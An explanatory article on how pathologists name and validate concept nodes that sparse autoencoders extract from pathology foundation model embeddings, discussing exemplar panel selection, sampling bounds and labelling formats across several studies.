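# How pathologists name and check the visual concepts learned by pathology AI

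## What a concept node is and why it needs a name

Pathology AI models turn pictures of stained tissue into long lists of numbers. Other programs use these lists to detect or grade a cancer, or to predict a mutation or a patient's survival. People cannot interpret the numbers directly, so researchers have begun to split the lists into thousands of simpler components, called concept nodes, and to ask pathologists what each one seems to represent. The pathologist looks at the images that activate a node most strongly and gives it a name such as "lymphocytes", "spindle cells" or "tissue fold". How much that name reveals about the model depends on what a concept node is, which depends on what the model receives as input.

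### What pathologists look for

A laboratory cuts a piece of tissue into slices a few micrometres thick and stains them, usually with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Hematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin colours the rest of the cell and the fibres between cells in shades of pink.

Pathologists spend much of their work on such a slide recognising cell types. Lymphocytes, which are immune cells, appear as small, round, dark nuclei with hardly any cell body around them. Epithelial cells line organs and glands, give rise to most adult cancers, and stick together in sheets or rings. Spindle cells are long and thin. Pathologists also examine the nuclei themselves. In malignant cells, these tend to be large, dark ("hyperchromatic") and unequal in size and shape ("pleomorphic"), and a dividing cell shows a mitotic figure.

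The arrangement of cells matters as much as the cells themselves. A gland is a ring of epithelial cells around an open space, the lumen, and a cancer often deforms it. The Gleason system grades prostate cancer by this glandular architecture, as Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) explain in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. A cribriform gland, which has several holes like a sieve, counts as pattern 4 on a scale where 5 is the worst. Around the glands lies the stroma, the supporting tissue of fibres and blood vessels. Dead tissue, or necrosis, shows as smudged pink debris. Some of these features are visible only at low magnification and others only at high magnification. *DaX* (2026), a paper on training one pathology model across magnifications, assigns tissue architecture to the low-magnification view and cell shape, abnormal nuclei and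 cell division to the high-magnification view.

The resulting terms are compound. For example, "glandular tumour with luminal necrosis" combines a cell type, an arrangement and a condition, and a pathologist would regard it as one ordinary finding.

### From slide to embedding

A scanner turns the glass slide into an image of a billion pixels or more. Training a network on images that large takes a lot of computation, so developers divide each image into a grid of equal squares. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes this as the typical procedure. Papers call the squares tiles or patches.

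*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called PICASSO. The team took 11,603 H&E slides, covering 32 types of cancer, from a public archive called The Cancer Genome Atlas. They discarded the empty background and cut the tissue into 153,889,118 patches, or about 13,000 per slide. Each patch is 256 pixels wide and covers 128 micrometres of tissue, the width of about sixteen lymphocytes side by side. A patch can hold several things at once, such as the edge of a gland, some stroma and a few immune cells, but it is too narrow to hold a large gland whole.

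Each patch then goes through a foundation model. PICASSO uses Virchow2, which has 632 million parameters and which Zimmermann, Vorontsov and colleagues (2024), in *Virchow2*, trained on 3.1 million slides without any diagnostic labels. The training works by comparison. The network receives altered views of the same piece of tissue, for example crops that overlap or copies with shifted colours, and training adjusts it until the views produce similar outputs. A second term in the objective spreads the outputs of the whole collection apart, since otherwise the network could satisfy the first one by giving every image the same output. What comes out for each patch is its embedding, a list of 1,280 numbers. (The PICASSO preprint gives 1,536 in one later passage, but Microsoft's specification of the model has 1,280.)

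This procedure does not tie any of the 1,280 numbers to a finding that a pathologist would recognise. *Prognostic RNA-splicing archetypes in breast cancer identified by extended pre-training*, which examines six such models, notes that it remains unclear which meaningful signals their embeddings contain. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) point out in *EXPOSE* that embeddings mix biological information with traces of the scanner, the staining and how the laboratory prepared the tissue.

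### Why a single number in the embedding is hard to read

One way to interpret the numbers is to take them one at a time, sorting all patches by the first number and checking what those at the top have in common. *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to interpret the features of a pathology model. Kim and colleagues cite it for the problem that a single dimension encodes several concepts at once. If a dimension rose with cell size, background colour and cell shape, the patches at the top of its list would have no one thing in common. Such a dimension is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns.

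There are two explanations, and both may apply. One is that the axes are arbitrary, so training can store "lymphocytes" as a direction in the 1,280-dimensional space that doesn't run along any single axis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this as the reason individual units look muddled. If the direction for lymphocytes spans 200 axes, each of the 200 corresponding numbers carries a small part of it, along with small parts of many other concepts.

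The other explanation is that a model may represent more patterns than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks, including one that had to represent five features in two dimensions. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. When each feature is rare, the interference seldom does harm because two interfering features seldom appear in the same input. Many tissue features are fairly rare, since most patches contain no colloid, no tissue folds and no sieve-like glands.

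Superposition remains a hypothesis about any particular model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this branch of research, cautions that polysemantic units do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause, and that the method described next can find interpretable features even in a model without superposition. Whether or not superposition is the cause, the remedy for someone who wants readable components is to look for better directions instead of reading along the axes.

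### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this search. It takes an embedding, rewrites it as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary, and then tries to rebuild the original embedding from that mixture. In PICASSO the encoder, which does the rewriting, is

$$c = \mathrm{TopK}(W_E z)$$

Here $z$ is the embedding and $W_E$ is a table of learned weights with one row per dictionary entry. Multiplying a row by the embedding gives a score for that entry. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets all others to zero. The surviving scores are the activations. The decoder rebuilds the embedding as

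$$z' = W_D c$$

where $W_D$ has one column per entry, each as long as the embedding itself. The rebuilt embedding $z'$ is simply the sum of the $k$ selected columns, each multiplied by its activation. (Both steps also add constant offsets, which Kim and colleagues leave out of the formulas.) Training adjusts the two tables to make the reconstruction loss, the average squared difference between original and copy over $N$ patches, as small as possible:

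$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z'_i - z_i \rVert^2$$

A concept node is one entry in this dictionary, made up of a row of $W_E$ and the matching column of $W_D$. The row determines which patches activate the node, and the column is what the node contributes to the embedding when active. Papers also call a concept node a feature, a latent or a dimension.

As a toy example, suppose an embedding has three numbers, the dictionary has four nodes, and $k$ is 2. The embedding of one patch is $z = (2, 1, 2.8)$.

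| Node | Row of $W_E$ | Score | Activation after TopK | Column of $W_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1.9 | 1.9 | (1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.9 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (⅓, −⅓, −⅓) | −0.6 | 0 | (1, −1, −1) |

The score of node 1 is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9, and the other scores are calculated the same way. Only nodes 1 and 2 keep their scores. The decoder adds 1.9 × (1, 0, 1) and 0.9 × (0, 1, 1) to get (1.9, 0.9, 2.8). This copy is off by 0.1 in two places, for a squared error of 0.02. Sparsity causes this error, since the copy would have been exact if node 3 had kept its score of 0.1.

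The decoder columns also show why the raw numbers are hard to interpret. Nodes 1, 3 and 4 all add to the first number of the embedding, so a first number of 2 could come from any of them. The columns also show crowding, since three dimensions have room for only three independent directions and the fourth has to overlap with the rest. For example, a patch that consists purely of node 4's pattern has embedding (2, −2, −2). Node 4 scores 2, but nodes 1 and 3 each score 1 even though their patterns are absent, and with $k = 2$ one of them stays active. Training finds weights and offsets that reduce such false activations but doesn't guarantee that none remain, so when a pathologist looks at patches where a node is only weakly active, some may be false activations.

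TopK is one way to enforce sparsity. The older alternative, which Witte and colleagues use, sets negative scores to zero, leaves all positive ones in place, and charges for them in the loss:

$$L = \lVert z' - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all activations times a constant $\lambda$. In the toy case, keeping node 3 at 0.1 removes an error of 0.02 and adds 0.1 × $\lambda$ to the penalty, so with the other activations held fixed, keeping it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is below 0.2. With this penalty, the number of active nodes varies from patch to patch, and the developer has to find a workable $\lambda$ by trial. Witte and colleagues searched over five values from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and used 0.00001. As a side effect, the penalty also shrinks activations that should be there. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and node 3 off, lowering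 node 1 from 1.9 to 1.8 slightly reduces the total loss even though it makes the copy less accurate.

TopK avoids that pull and fixes the count exactly. But a plain patch of muscle then gets as many active nodes as a crowded tumour margin, and some of the nodes on the plain patch are probably active only to reach the required count. Zafeiriou and colleagues compromise by fixing the average over a batch at 48 active nodes per patch, so individual patches can have more or fewer.

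### PICASSO in numbers

PICASSO's dictionary has 40,960 nodes, 32 for every number in the embedding. Kim and colleagues trained it on 80% of their patches, somewhat over 120 million, in about 14 hours on a single graphics card. They tested limits of 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100 active nodes per patch and chose 30, the lowest limit that still reconstructed the embeddings well.

The copies account for more than 80% of the variance, or differences, among the patches' embeddings. Two standard methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, did worse with the same number of components. The comparison slightly favors the sparse autoencoder, because principal component analysis must use the same 30 components for every patch, while PICASSO can use a different 30 out of 40,960 each time. In a more practical test, classifiers were given the copies in place of the original embeddings, and their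 predicted probabilities hardly changed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, was below 0.01).

So the nodes keep most of what those classifiers need. But the copies still lack up to a fifth of the variance, and careful naming can't recover it. The missing part could include a rare pattern that contributes little to the overall variance, and a test of average performance probably wouldn't reveal the loss.

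Most nodes in the dictionary are active too rarely to study easily. About 10,000 of the 40,960 are active on more than 0.1% of patches. If all were used equally, each would be active on 0.07%, so usage is uneven, and the other 31,000 or so are the less used nodes. A node at the 0.1% cut-off is still active on over 120,000 patches in the training set. Reviewing just the 10,000 more active nodes would take a pathologist more than 330 hours at two minutes each.

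### Where the names come from

The loss measures only how closely the copy matches the embedding, and it includes no clinical terms. In the toy case, swapping nodes 1 and 2, rows and columns together, would leave the loss exactly the same. The loss would also be the same whether node 1 tracked lymphocytes, a tissue fold or the purple of one hospital's stain. The foundation model was trained without diagnostic labels too, so neither of the two networks behind a node was trained on pathology terms.

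The finding that many nodes look familiar to pathologists is therefore empirical, and rather striking. Kim and colleagues show nodes whose strongest patches contain dense lymphocytes, spindle cells, or glands filled with colloid. They also found five nodes for tissue folds, as expected from training that rewards any recurring visual pattern, useful or not. *SCALE* (2026), which trains a dictionary of 12,288 nodes with the L1 penalty, appropriately calls each one a "candidate morphological concept". The dictionary is also not unique. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and obtained different sets of features.

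People have to supply the names. For PICASSO, two pathologists examined the patches that activated a node most strongly and described what the patches had in common, using computer-generated images to help with subtle cases. Zafeiriou and colleagues started from the names instead. They took tissue samples on which pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, and trained their sparse autoencoder further so that some nodes matched the outlines. This gave names to 69 of the 2,048 nodes. It also changed the nodes, so the extra training is part of the reason they match their names.

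Other methods start with concepts that people have already named. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. Concept bottleneck models must predict a list of concepts chosen in advance and derive the diagnosis from those predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive a finished model is to concepts that people have defined. Such methods can miss a pattern that nobody thought to list. A sparse autoencoder can pick it up, but someone then has to work out what it is.

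An unnamed node is of little use to anyone checking a model. If a tumour detector depends heavily on one numbered node, the checker needs to know whether that node responds to malignant nuclei, which would be reassuring, or to tissue folds, which would be alarming. The evidence behind the names is still thin. According to the abstract of *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting such nodes, few studies test whether the nodes agree with expert judgement. "The pathologist called it lymphocytes" can also mean several things, and a study that supports one of them may not support the others, so five questions need separate answers.

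1. Is the panel coherent? The patches shown to the pathologist should share one recognisable pattern. If half of them show lymphocytes and half show folded tissue, no single name will do.

2. Does the name fit the panel? A coherent panel can still get a poor name. One influential PICASSO node responds to lymphocytes mixed with tumour cells. "Lymphocytes" would be true of its patches and would leave out half of what they show.

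3. Does the name hold beyond the panel? The panel is a tiny, extreme sample of the patches on which the node is active, which for a commonly active PICASSO node number more than a hundred thousand. At moderate activation the node may respond to something else.

4. Do other pathologists agree? One expert's label may reflect that expert's training or habits of description, and a second expert may see a different pattern in the same images.

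5. Does the model use the feature? A node can track lymphocytes faithfully while the tumour detector built on the embedding ignores it. Innani and colleagues keep two properties apart here: whether changing a feature changes the prediction, and whether the explanation makes sense to a pathologist. A model can have either one without the other. Looking at patches, however carefully, bears only on the second, because the panel shows what turns a node on and contains no information about what the rest of the system does with it.

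## Choosing the images a pathologist is shown

A pathologist has time to look at only ten or twenty of the patches that activate a node, and researchers usually pick the ones that activate it most strongly. Those patches are easy to find and tend to look alike, which makes them easier to name. Whether the name also fits the other patches depends on how the researchers choose which ones to show.

### Building the panel

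The researcher first picks a probe set, the collection of patches to search for examples. A program then computes the node's activation on every patch, and the few patches with the highest activations become the node's exemplar panel.

*SCALE* follows this recipe with the ten strongest patches from its sparse autoencoder's training data. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues) also uses the top ten, but from a probe set of only 10,000 normal and 10,000 tumour patches. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows only four of the top 16 patches for each node in its main figure.

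The ranking can only include patches from the probe set. For example, a node might respond most strongly to thyroid colloid, which is smooth and pink, and more weakly to other smooth pink material. If the probe set has no thyroid tissue, the node's top ten patches might all show protein-rich fluid in blood vessels, and a pathologist would reasonably name the node after that fluid.

Stains matter in the same way. Le and colleagues trained on both H&E slides and immunohistochemistry slides, which use antibodies to colour one chosen protein. Of their 3,072 nodes, 1,451 were specific to immunohistochemistry, 374 were specific to H&E, and 247 had both stains among their hundred strongest patches. If the probe set contained only H&E slides, a pathologist would have to name many of the immunohistochemistry nodes from their weaker responses, or would have no images to name them from.

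A probe set that contains every tissue can still overrepresent some, because larger specimens yield more patches. In the archive behind *HERO* (2026), a pathology foundation model, the female genital tract accounts for 7% of the slides but 27% of the patches, while lung accounts for 18% of the slides but only 10% of the patches. If a probe set drew patches uniformly from that archive, nearly three times as many genital tract patches as lung patches would compete for the top of a ranking. *HERO* avoids this imbalance in its training data by setting quotas for groups of similar-looking patches, and a probe set could do the same.

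### The interpretability illusion

The best-known warning about probe sets comes from research on text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, or neurons. They searched four collections, 624,712 sentences in all, for the ten sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked what various songs mean. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

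A reader who saw only one of these lists would have been convinced that the neuron had a simple meaning. Across the four collections, the neurons the team examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The study also had a control that pathology studies could use for their image panels. The annotators did not know whether they were seeing top-ranked sentences or ten random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But when the team ranked sentences along randomly chosen directions in the embedding space, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets. A coherent panel is therefore weak evidence that the direction is a meaningful unit in the model.

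Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to similar sentences having similar embeddings. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the embedding space, so the sentences at the far end differ between collections. Unusual sentences strengthened the illusion in the Quora set, where the 1% lying farthest from the rest took 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the team removed them.

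Pathology embeddings also place similar-looking patches close together, so the same thing could happen with a probe set from one organ or one hospital. The BERT study doesn't establish how often it would, because it examined raw neurons and random directions, and sparse autoencoders are designed to find better directions than those. Even in BERT, some patterns held across collections. The team split the sentences into fifths by activation and counted how often each common word appeared in each fifth. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It did so consistently in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, and looking at only one collection would not have shown which pairs those were.

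### Panel size, patients, magnification and marking

Small panels of images look more uniform than large ones. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) clustered image segments that skin cancer classifiers represented similarly. They kept at most 40 segments per cluster, choosing those nearest its centre, and note that keeping more would make the concepts less coherent. The same trade-off applies when ranking patches by activation. If the top ten patches look uniform but the top forty do not, the forty probably show more accurately what the node responds to.

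Ten patches can also be much weaker evidence than ten independent examples, because all ten may come from the same slide. One slide yields thousands of patches, and a plain ranking doesn't limit how many are chosen from each slide. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so a pathologist might write "clear cell tumour" for a node that responds to that slide's washed-out colour. A simple remedy is to allow only one patch per patient.

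*Mapping the landscape of histomorphological cancer phenotypes using self-supervised learning* (Claudio Quiros, Coudray and colleagues, 2022) checked for this problem. It sorted about 411,000 patches from 452 lung cancer patients into 46 clusters and counted the patients and institutions represented in each. All but one cluster contained patches from at least 78 patients and at least 8 of the 33 institutions. Counts this high make a single odd slide an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out a technical cause, since many hospitals have slides with folds and blur. Such counts would be just as informative beside a concept node's name.

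Magnification limits which names a pathologist can give. Le and colleagues used patches 56 micrometres wide, and their nodes include ones for plasma cells and red blood cells. Claudio Quiros and colleagues used patches eight times as wide, which are large enough to show the growth patterns pathologists use to grade lung adenocarcinoma. A pathologist who sees only a small patch may write "epithelial cells" where a wider view would show a cribriform gland. Showing the surrounding tissue helps, but the pathologist may then choose a name that depends on it. The model never received that tissue as part of the patch, so the node could not have responded to it directly.

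Even at the right magnification, a patch usually shows several things at once. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. The images that activate it most strongly would probably show whole birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the unit was responding to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Similarly, if lymphocytes usually surround a certain kind of tumour gland, a pathologist could not tell which of the two mattered. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) objects to top-ranked images because a name based on them depends on whatever happens to occur together.

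Several nodes are active on each patch, so the ten patches that activate a node most strongly may share a feature that comes mainly from another node. *SCALE* averages the activations of all nodes across these ten patches, because the look of a concept may depend on several nodes together.

Marking the active region would help narrow down what a feature represents, but a PICASSO node has one activation for the whole patch, so finding a region to outline requires further calculation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports features that are not confined to one place, and warns that displaying the top images or image regions does not work for them. When crowded cells or a bluish stain fill an entire patch, an outline around one corner would mislead. A small active region does not guarantee an easy name either. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no reliable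 relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood the unit.

### How well people predict a response from exemplars

Researchers can test whether viewers have learned anything from a panel. Zimmermann and colleagues showed online workers nine images that activated a unit most strongly and nine that activated it least. The workers then saw two new images and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Across nine vision models, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

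In that version, the new images also came from the extreme ends of the ranking. For two of the models, the team kept the same reference images but took the new ones from slightly further in, starting at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and further at the 95th and 85th. Units that people had understood well in the easy version were not always understandable in the harder ones.

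Some loss is natural, because the two new images differ less in activation. The team also considered whether the milder images might belong to a separate group with its own meaning, but the activations of each unit they plotted formed a single smooth peak, which counts against that explanation. People seem to have learned what the extremes looked like and not much about the rest.

The experiment tested ordinary units in models of everyday photographs, so its result may be too pessimistic for concept nodes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, suggest that the most strongly activating images may describe sparse autoencoder nodes better than they describe raw neurons. For one plasma-cell node, Le and colleagues found that the number of plasma cells rose steadily with activation across the whole range. The percentiles also need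 adjusting for concept nodes, because a PICASSO node at the 0.1% cut-off is inactive on 999 patches out of 1,000, which makes its 99th percentile zero. A fair experiment would have to rank only the patches on which the node is active.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured more directly how well names match activations, again in models of everyday photographs. They took names that five automatic methods had produced for 200 neurons and asked workers which of 90 images per neuron showed the named thing. They used the answers to estimate the correlation between the name and the neuron's activation over all images, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The best method averaged 0.19 and the other four between 0.12 and 0.16. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which may have lowered these figures. The best method was also the only one designed to fit the full range of activations.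 The team thinks that focusing on the images that activate a neuron most strongly made some of the other methods' names too specific.

These experiments do support one part of the usual practice, showing real images. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), two earlier studies found that people predicted a unit's response better from real images than from synthetic ones optimised to activate it. Perturbation series are also generated, but they start from a real patch and change it gradually, so this finding may not apply to them.

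### What ten matching patches prove

If a node is active on 10,000 patches out of a million, its top ten patches are 0.1% of those 10,000. Even if a pathologist calls all ten "lymphocytes", up to 9,990 of the patches could still show something else.

For ten randomly chosen active patches, there is a definite answer. If a share $p$ of the active patches does not fit the name, the chance that $n$ random ones all fit is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect run:

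$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Random active patches, all fitting the name | Share of active patches that may still not fit (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |

Even if all ten images shown fit the concept, as many as 2,600 of the 10,000 could still be misfits. When 25 images are shown, finding one misfit instead of none raises the upper bound on the share of misfits from 11% to 18%.

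The formula does not apply to the top ten patches, because they are not a random sample. If the node's 2,000 strongest patches show lymphocytes and its other 8,000 active patches show small, dark tumour cells, the top ten will all fit the name "lymphocytes" even though 80% of the active patches do not. Ten patches chosen at random would all fit only about once in ten million tries. The top ten would look the same if all 10,000 patches showed lymphocytes, so they put no upper limit on how many of the others do not fit the name.

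The share of the images activating a feature that a top-ten panel shows varies widely between features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) trained dictionaries of coarse to fine features for radiology images. With one of its two underlying models, the typical coarse feature was active on about 17,000 images and the typical fine one on 152, so ten images would be about 0.06% of the total for the coarse feature and almost 7% for the fine one.

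Even a random sample has limits. The bound applies only to active patches in this probe set, and patches from a different hospital could have a different share of misfits. The share of misfits also depends on how specific the name is. In a probe set that is half tumour, "tumour" would fit about half of the patches chosen without regard to the node. Finally, a sample of active patches can't reveal lymphocytes that the node fails to respond to.

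### Other ways to fill a panel

Alternatively, a panel could sample across the range of activation, showing five patches from each fifth of the active range. Oikarinen and colleagues describe an existing method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, that similarly divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and explains each separately. If the name "lymphocytes" fits only the top two fifths, the pathologist can narrow the label to "lymphocytes at high activation". The estimate for each range is imprecise, however. Even if all five patches fit the name, the upper bound on the share of misfits in that range is 45%. Misfits in the lowest range also deserve less weight, because some weak activations are false ones of the kind that crowding in the dictionary produces, and they contribute little to the embedding.

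Another option is to add contrasting patches. Zimmermann and colleagues did this with their nine least activating images, and Le and colleagues compared patches from the top and bottom 5% when they examined the raw embedding. The bottom of the ranking is less useful for a sparse node, because the node is at zero on nearly every patch and the "lowest" ones are arbitrary tissue. Near misses are better. For a node labelled "lymphocytes", these would be inactive patches that contain plasma cells, small dark tumour cells or lymphocytes themselves. Inactive patches with lymphocytes would show that the node doesn't respond to all lymphocytes, which a sample of active patches can't show.

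Someone has to propose a name for the concept before anyone can look for near misses, which are patches that resemble it. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, to guess where the named concept appeared. They then sampled images more often when the guess and the neuron's activation together had more influence on the correlation, and corrected the result for the uneven sampling. This took about a thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach similar accuracy. In pathology, the guesses would have to come from a model trained on tissue images, and the judgements from pathologists. Oikarinen and colleagues say that specialised concepts may require expert raters.

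The simplest alternative is a random sample, which pathology researchers have used for years with clusters of patches. In *Predicting biochemical recurrence of prostate cancer with artificial intelligence* (2022), Pinckaers, van Ipenburg and colleagues trained neural networks on small cores of tissue from removed prostates. The networks predicted how soon a patient's blood level of the protein PSA would rise again, which is usually the first sign that the cancer has returned. To see what one of the networks had learned, the team cut the cores into patches 256 micrometres wide, recorded the network's internal numbers for each patch, and sorted the patches into 15 clusters.

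A pathologist with a special interest in urological pathology then inspected 25 random patches from each cluster, without knowing the patients' characteristics or the network's predictions. The clusters from cores with the worst predictions showed mainly Gleason pattern 4 and some pattern 5, and the most adverse of these clusters showed cribriform growth. Two intermediate clusters showed mainly stroma and less aggressive growth. The two clusters with the most favourable predictions showed mainly pattern 3, with well-formed glands.

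The blinding makes this agreement with the Gleason system more convincing, because the pathologist could not have adjusted the descriptions to match the predicted risk. Choosing patches at random also helped reveal mixtures such as "mainly pattern 4 and some pattern 5", where a panel of the most typical patches could easily have hidden the pattern 5. However, only one pathologist did this step, and the study's clusters are simpler than concept nodes because each patch belongs to exactly one cluster, so there are no degrees of membership to sample across.

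The main obstacle to doing the same for a large dictionary is the number of patches pathologists would have to review. Pinckaers and colleagues needed 375 patches for their 15 clusters. Claudio Quiros and colleagues had three pathologists assess 100 random patches from each of 46 clusters, or 4,600 patches. At 25 patches each, PICASSO's 10,000 more active nodes would require 250,000. A sensible compromise is to name nodes from their strongest patches and use random samples only for nodes whose names someone intends to rely on.

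## How pathologists turn a panel into a label

Once researchers have picked the patches, a pathologist has to describe what they have in common. Studies word this request differently, and the wording affects the answer. A pathologist who is asked to name the shared pattern will usually come up with a name, while one who is asked whether there is a shared pattern can say no.

### The naming task in PICASSO

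Kim and colleagues worked with two board-certified pathologists. In the first stage, the pathologists viewed the test-set patches that activated each node most strongly and looked for a common, dominant pattern to describe in standard histopathological terms. The test set held about 15 million patches from slides not used to train the sparse autoencoder. The first stage produced preliminary labels for the clearer nodes, such as "dense lymphocytes" and "glandular structures". The second stage used generated images for subtler nodes.

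The word "dominant" could mislead pathologists, because the dominant pattern in a patch is usually whatever fills most of it, and the node may respond to something smaller. For example, if a node responds to a thin band of fibrous tissue at the edge of a tumour, every patch in its panel might be mostly tumour, and a pathologist who followed the instruction would write "tumour". The instruction also implies that a common pattern exists, and the annotators in the BERT experiment sometimes found one even in random sets.

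The preprint's main text omits most of what a reader would need to judge these labels, including the panel size, the number of nodes labelled, whether the two pathologists were blinded, whether they worked separately, and how often they agreed. Taken literally, the phrase "each concept node" would mean 40,960 panels, but the main figures show only about two dozen labels. Kim and colleagues report that the pathologists confirmed the concepts as recognisable and clinically meaningful, but without a count, that could describe nearly all of the nodes or a well-chosen few. Kim and colleagues are more cautious about the top patches, which they say revealed coherent patterns "in some cases".

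Both pathologists also appear to be authors, since the contributions list credits two authors with annotating and interpreting the concepts. This is understandable, because the work is long and needs people who know the project. But authors know what they hope to find, which makes the missing details about blinding and agreement more important.

### A dictionary small enough to name in full

Sun and colleagues had a much easier job, because only 74 of their 2,048 nodes were ever active. Their system, ProtoMIL, classifies slides directly from node activations. They trained its sparse autoencoder on 7.7 million patches from two public collections, Camelyon16 (lymph nodes from breast cancer patients) and PANDA (prostate biopsies).

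In ProtoMIL, a patch activated about ten of the 74 nodes on average, so a typical node was active on roughly one patch in seven, or about a million patches. That is far more often than a typical PICASSO node. Each ProtoMIL panel of ten patches therefore has to represent a very large and probably very mixed group.

The labels range from obvious to highly technical. Five nodes responded to artifacts and were labelled "blue ink", "yellow ink", "pen marker", "black pigments" and "out of focus". Someone without medical training could check most of these. Sun and colleagues later switched off artifact nodes to see whether the classifier could do without them. The most technical labels include "epithelial tumor cells with rosette formation" (a rosette is a ring of cells arranged like petals) and one describing tumour cells with "amphophilic vacuolated cytoplasm" (cell bodies that take up both stains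 and contain bubble-like spaces).

One pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts detected on Camelyon16 and 86% of those on PANDA captured monosemantic pathology features. Both figures come from the same dictionary, which fits the earlier point that a node can look cleaner in one probe set than in another. The denominators are unclear. Neither 55 nor 56 out of 74 rounds to 75%, so the Camelyon16 figure probably refers to a smaller set of nodes, whose size the paper does not give. It is also unclear how the pathologist counted "blue ink", which is a single pattern but not really a pathology feature.

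These results are still more informative than PICASSO's, because Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some nodes remain polysemantic. The true share may be higher than 14% to 25%, since the ten strongest patches tend to look more alike than the rest.

### Free text, yes-or-no answers and fixed lists

PICASSO and ProtoMIL collected free text. Free text lets a pathologist record anything, including a pattern that nobody expected, but it is hard to compare or count. For example, PICASSO's labels include both "Tumor with fibrosis" and "Tumor w/ fibrous stroma", and a reader cannot tell whether the pathologists saw two patterns or described one pattern in two ways.

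A yes-or-no judgement is quicker to make and easy to count. Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues used one in *CytoSAE* for images of single blood cells. They trained a dictionary of 49,152 nodes on 41,906 images, and about 2,900 of the nodes had a high average activation. They sorted these into ten clusters and drew five nodes at random from each. A specialist in blood cell morphology with about 15 years of experience then decided whether each of the 50 nodes represented a meaningful concept.

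Random selection is a strength because it prevented anyone from picking the best-looking nodes. But Dasdelen and colleagues report only that the expert confirmed various relevant features, not how many of the 50 passed. Even a sample this small would have given a useful estimate of the share of all strongly active nodes that would pass. If 40 had passed, that share would probably have been between 67% and 89%, ignoring the weighting that clusters of unequal size require.

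A "yes" doesn't identify the pattern, so it is most useful alongside a name. But a pathologist may be sure that ten patches belong together and have no good word for them, or may have a word that fits only eight of the ten. Researchers can also treat the judgement of coherence as a separate result, as *Histoscope* did when its two blinded pathologists judged 82% of panels monosemantic.

The third format is a fixed vocabulary. Zafeiriou and colleagues used nine structures that pathologists had outlined on prostate tissue, with three readers per sample. Their extra training added a switch, called a gate, for every pairing of a node and a structure, and penalized open gates. A node received a structure's name if the gate for that pairing ended up more than half open. Three of the nine structures were too rare to model reliably, which left six names.

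| Structure | Nodes with this name |
|---|---|
| Cribriform glands | 24 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 |
| Well-formed glands | 16 |
| Cords of tumour cells | 15 |
| Solid groups of tumour cells | 12 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside the tumour) | 5 |

The numbers add up to 89, but only 69 nodes have names, so some have two or more. Most of the nodes for comedonecrosis and solid groups also count as nodes for cords, because these structures appeared together in the readers' drawings. Each name belongs to a set of nodes. To map cribriform glands on a slide, the system adds up the activations of all 24 cribriform nodes, and no single node has to look cribriform on its own.

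Choosing labels from a fixed list makes them consistent, but pathologists then cannot name anything that is not on the list. The other 1,979 nodes stayed unnamed, and some may respond to ordinary features such as muscle or lymphocytes.

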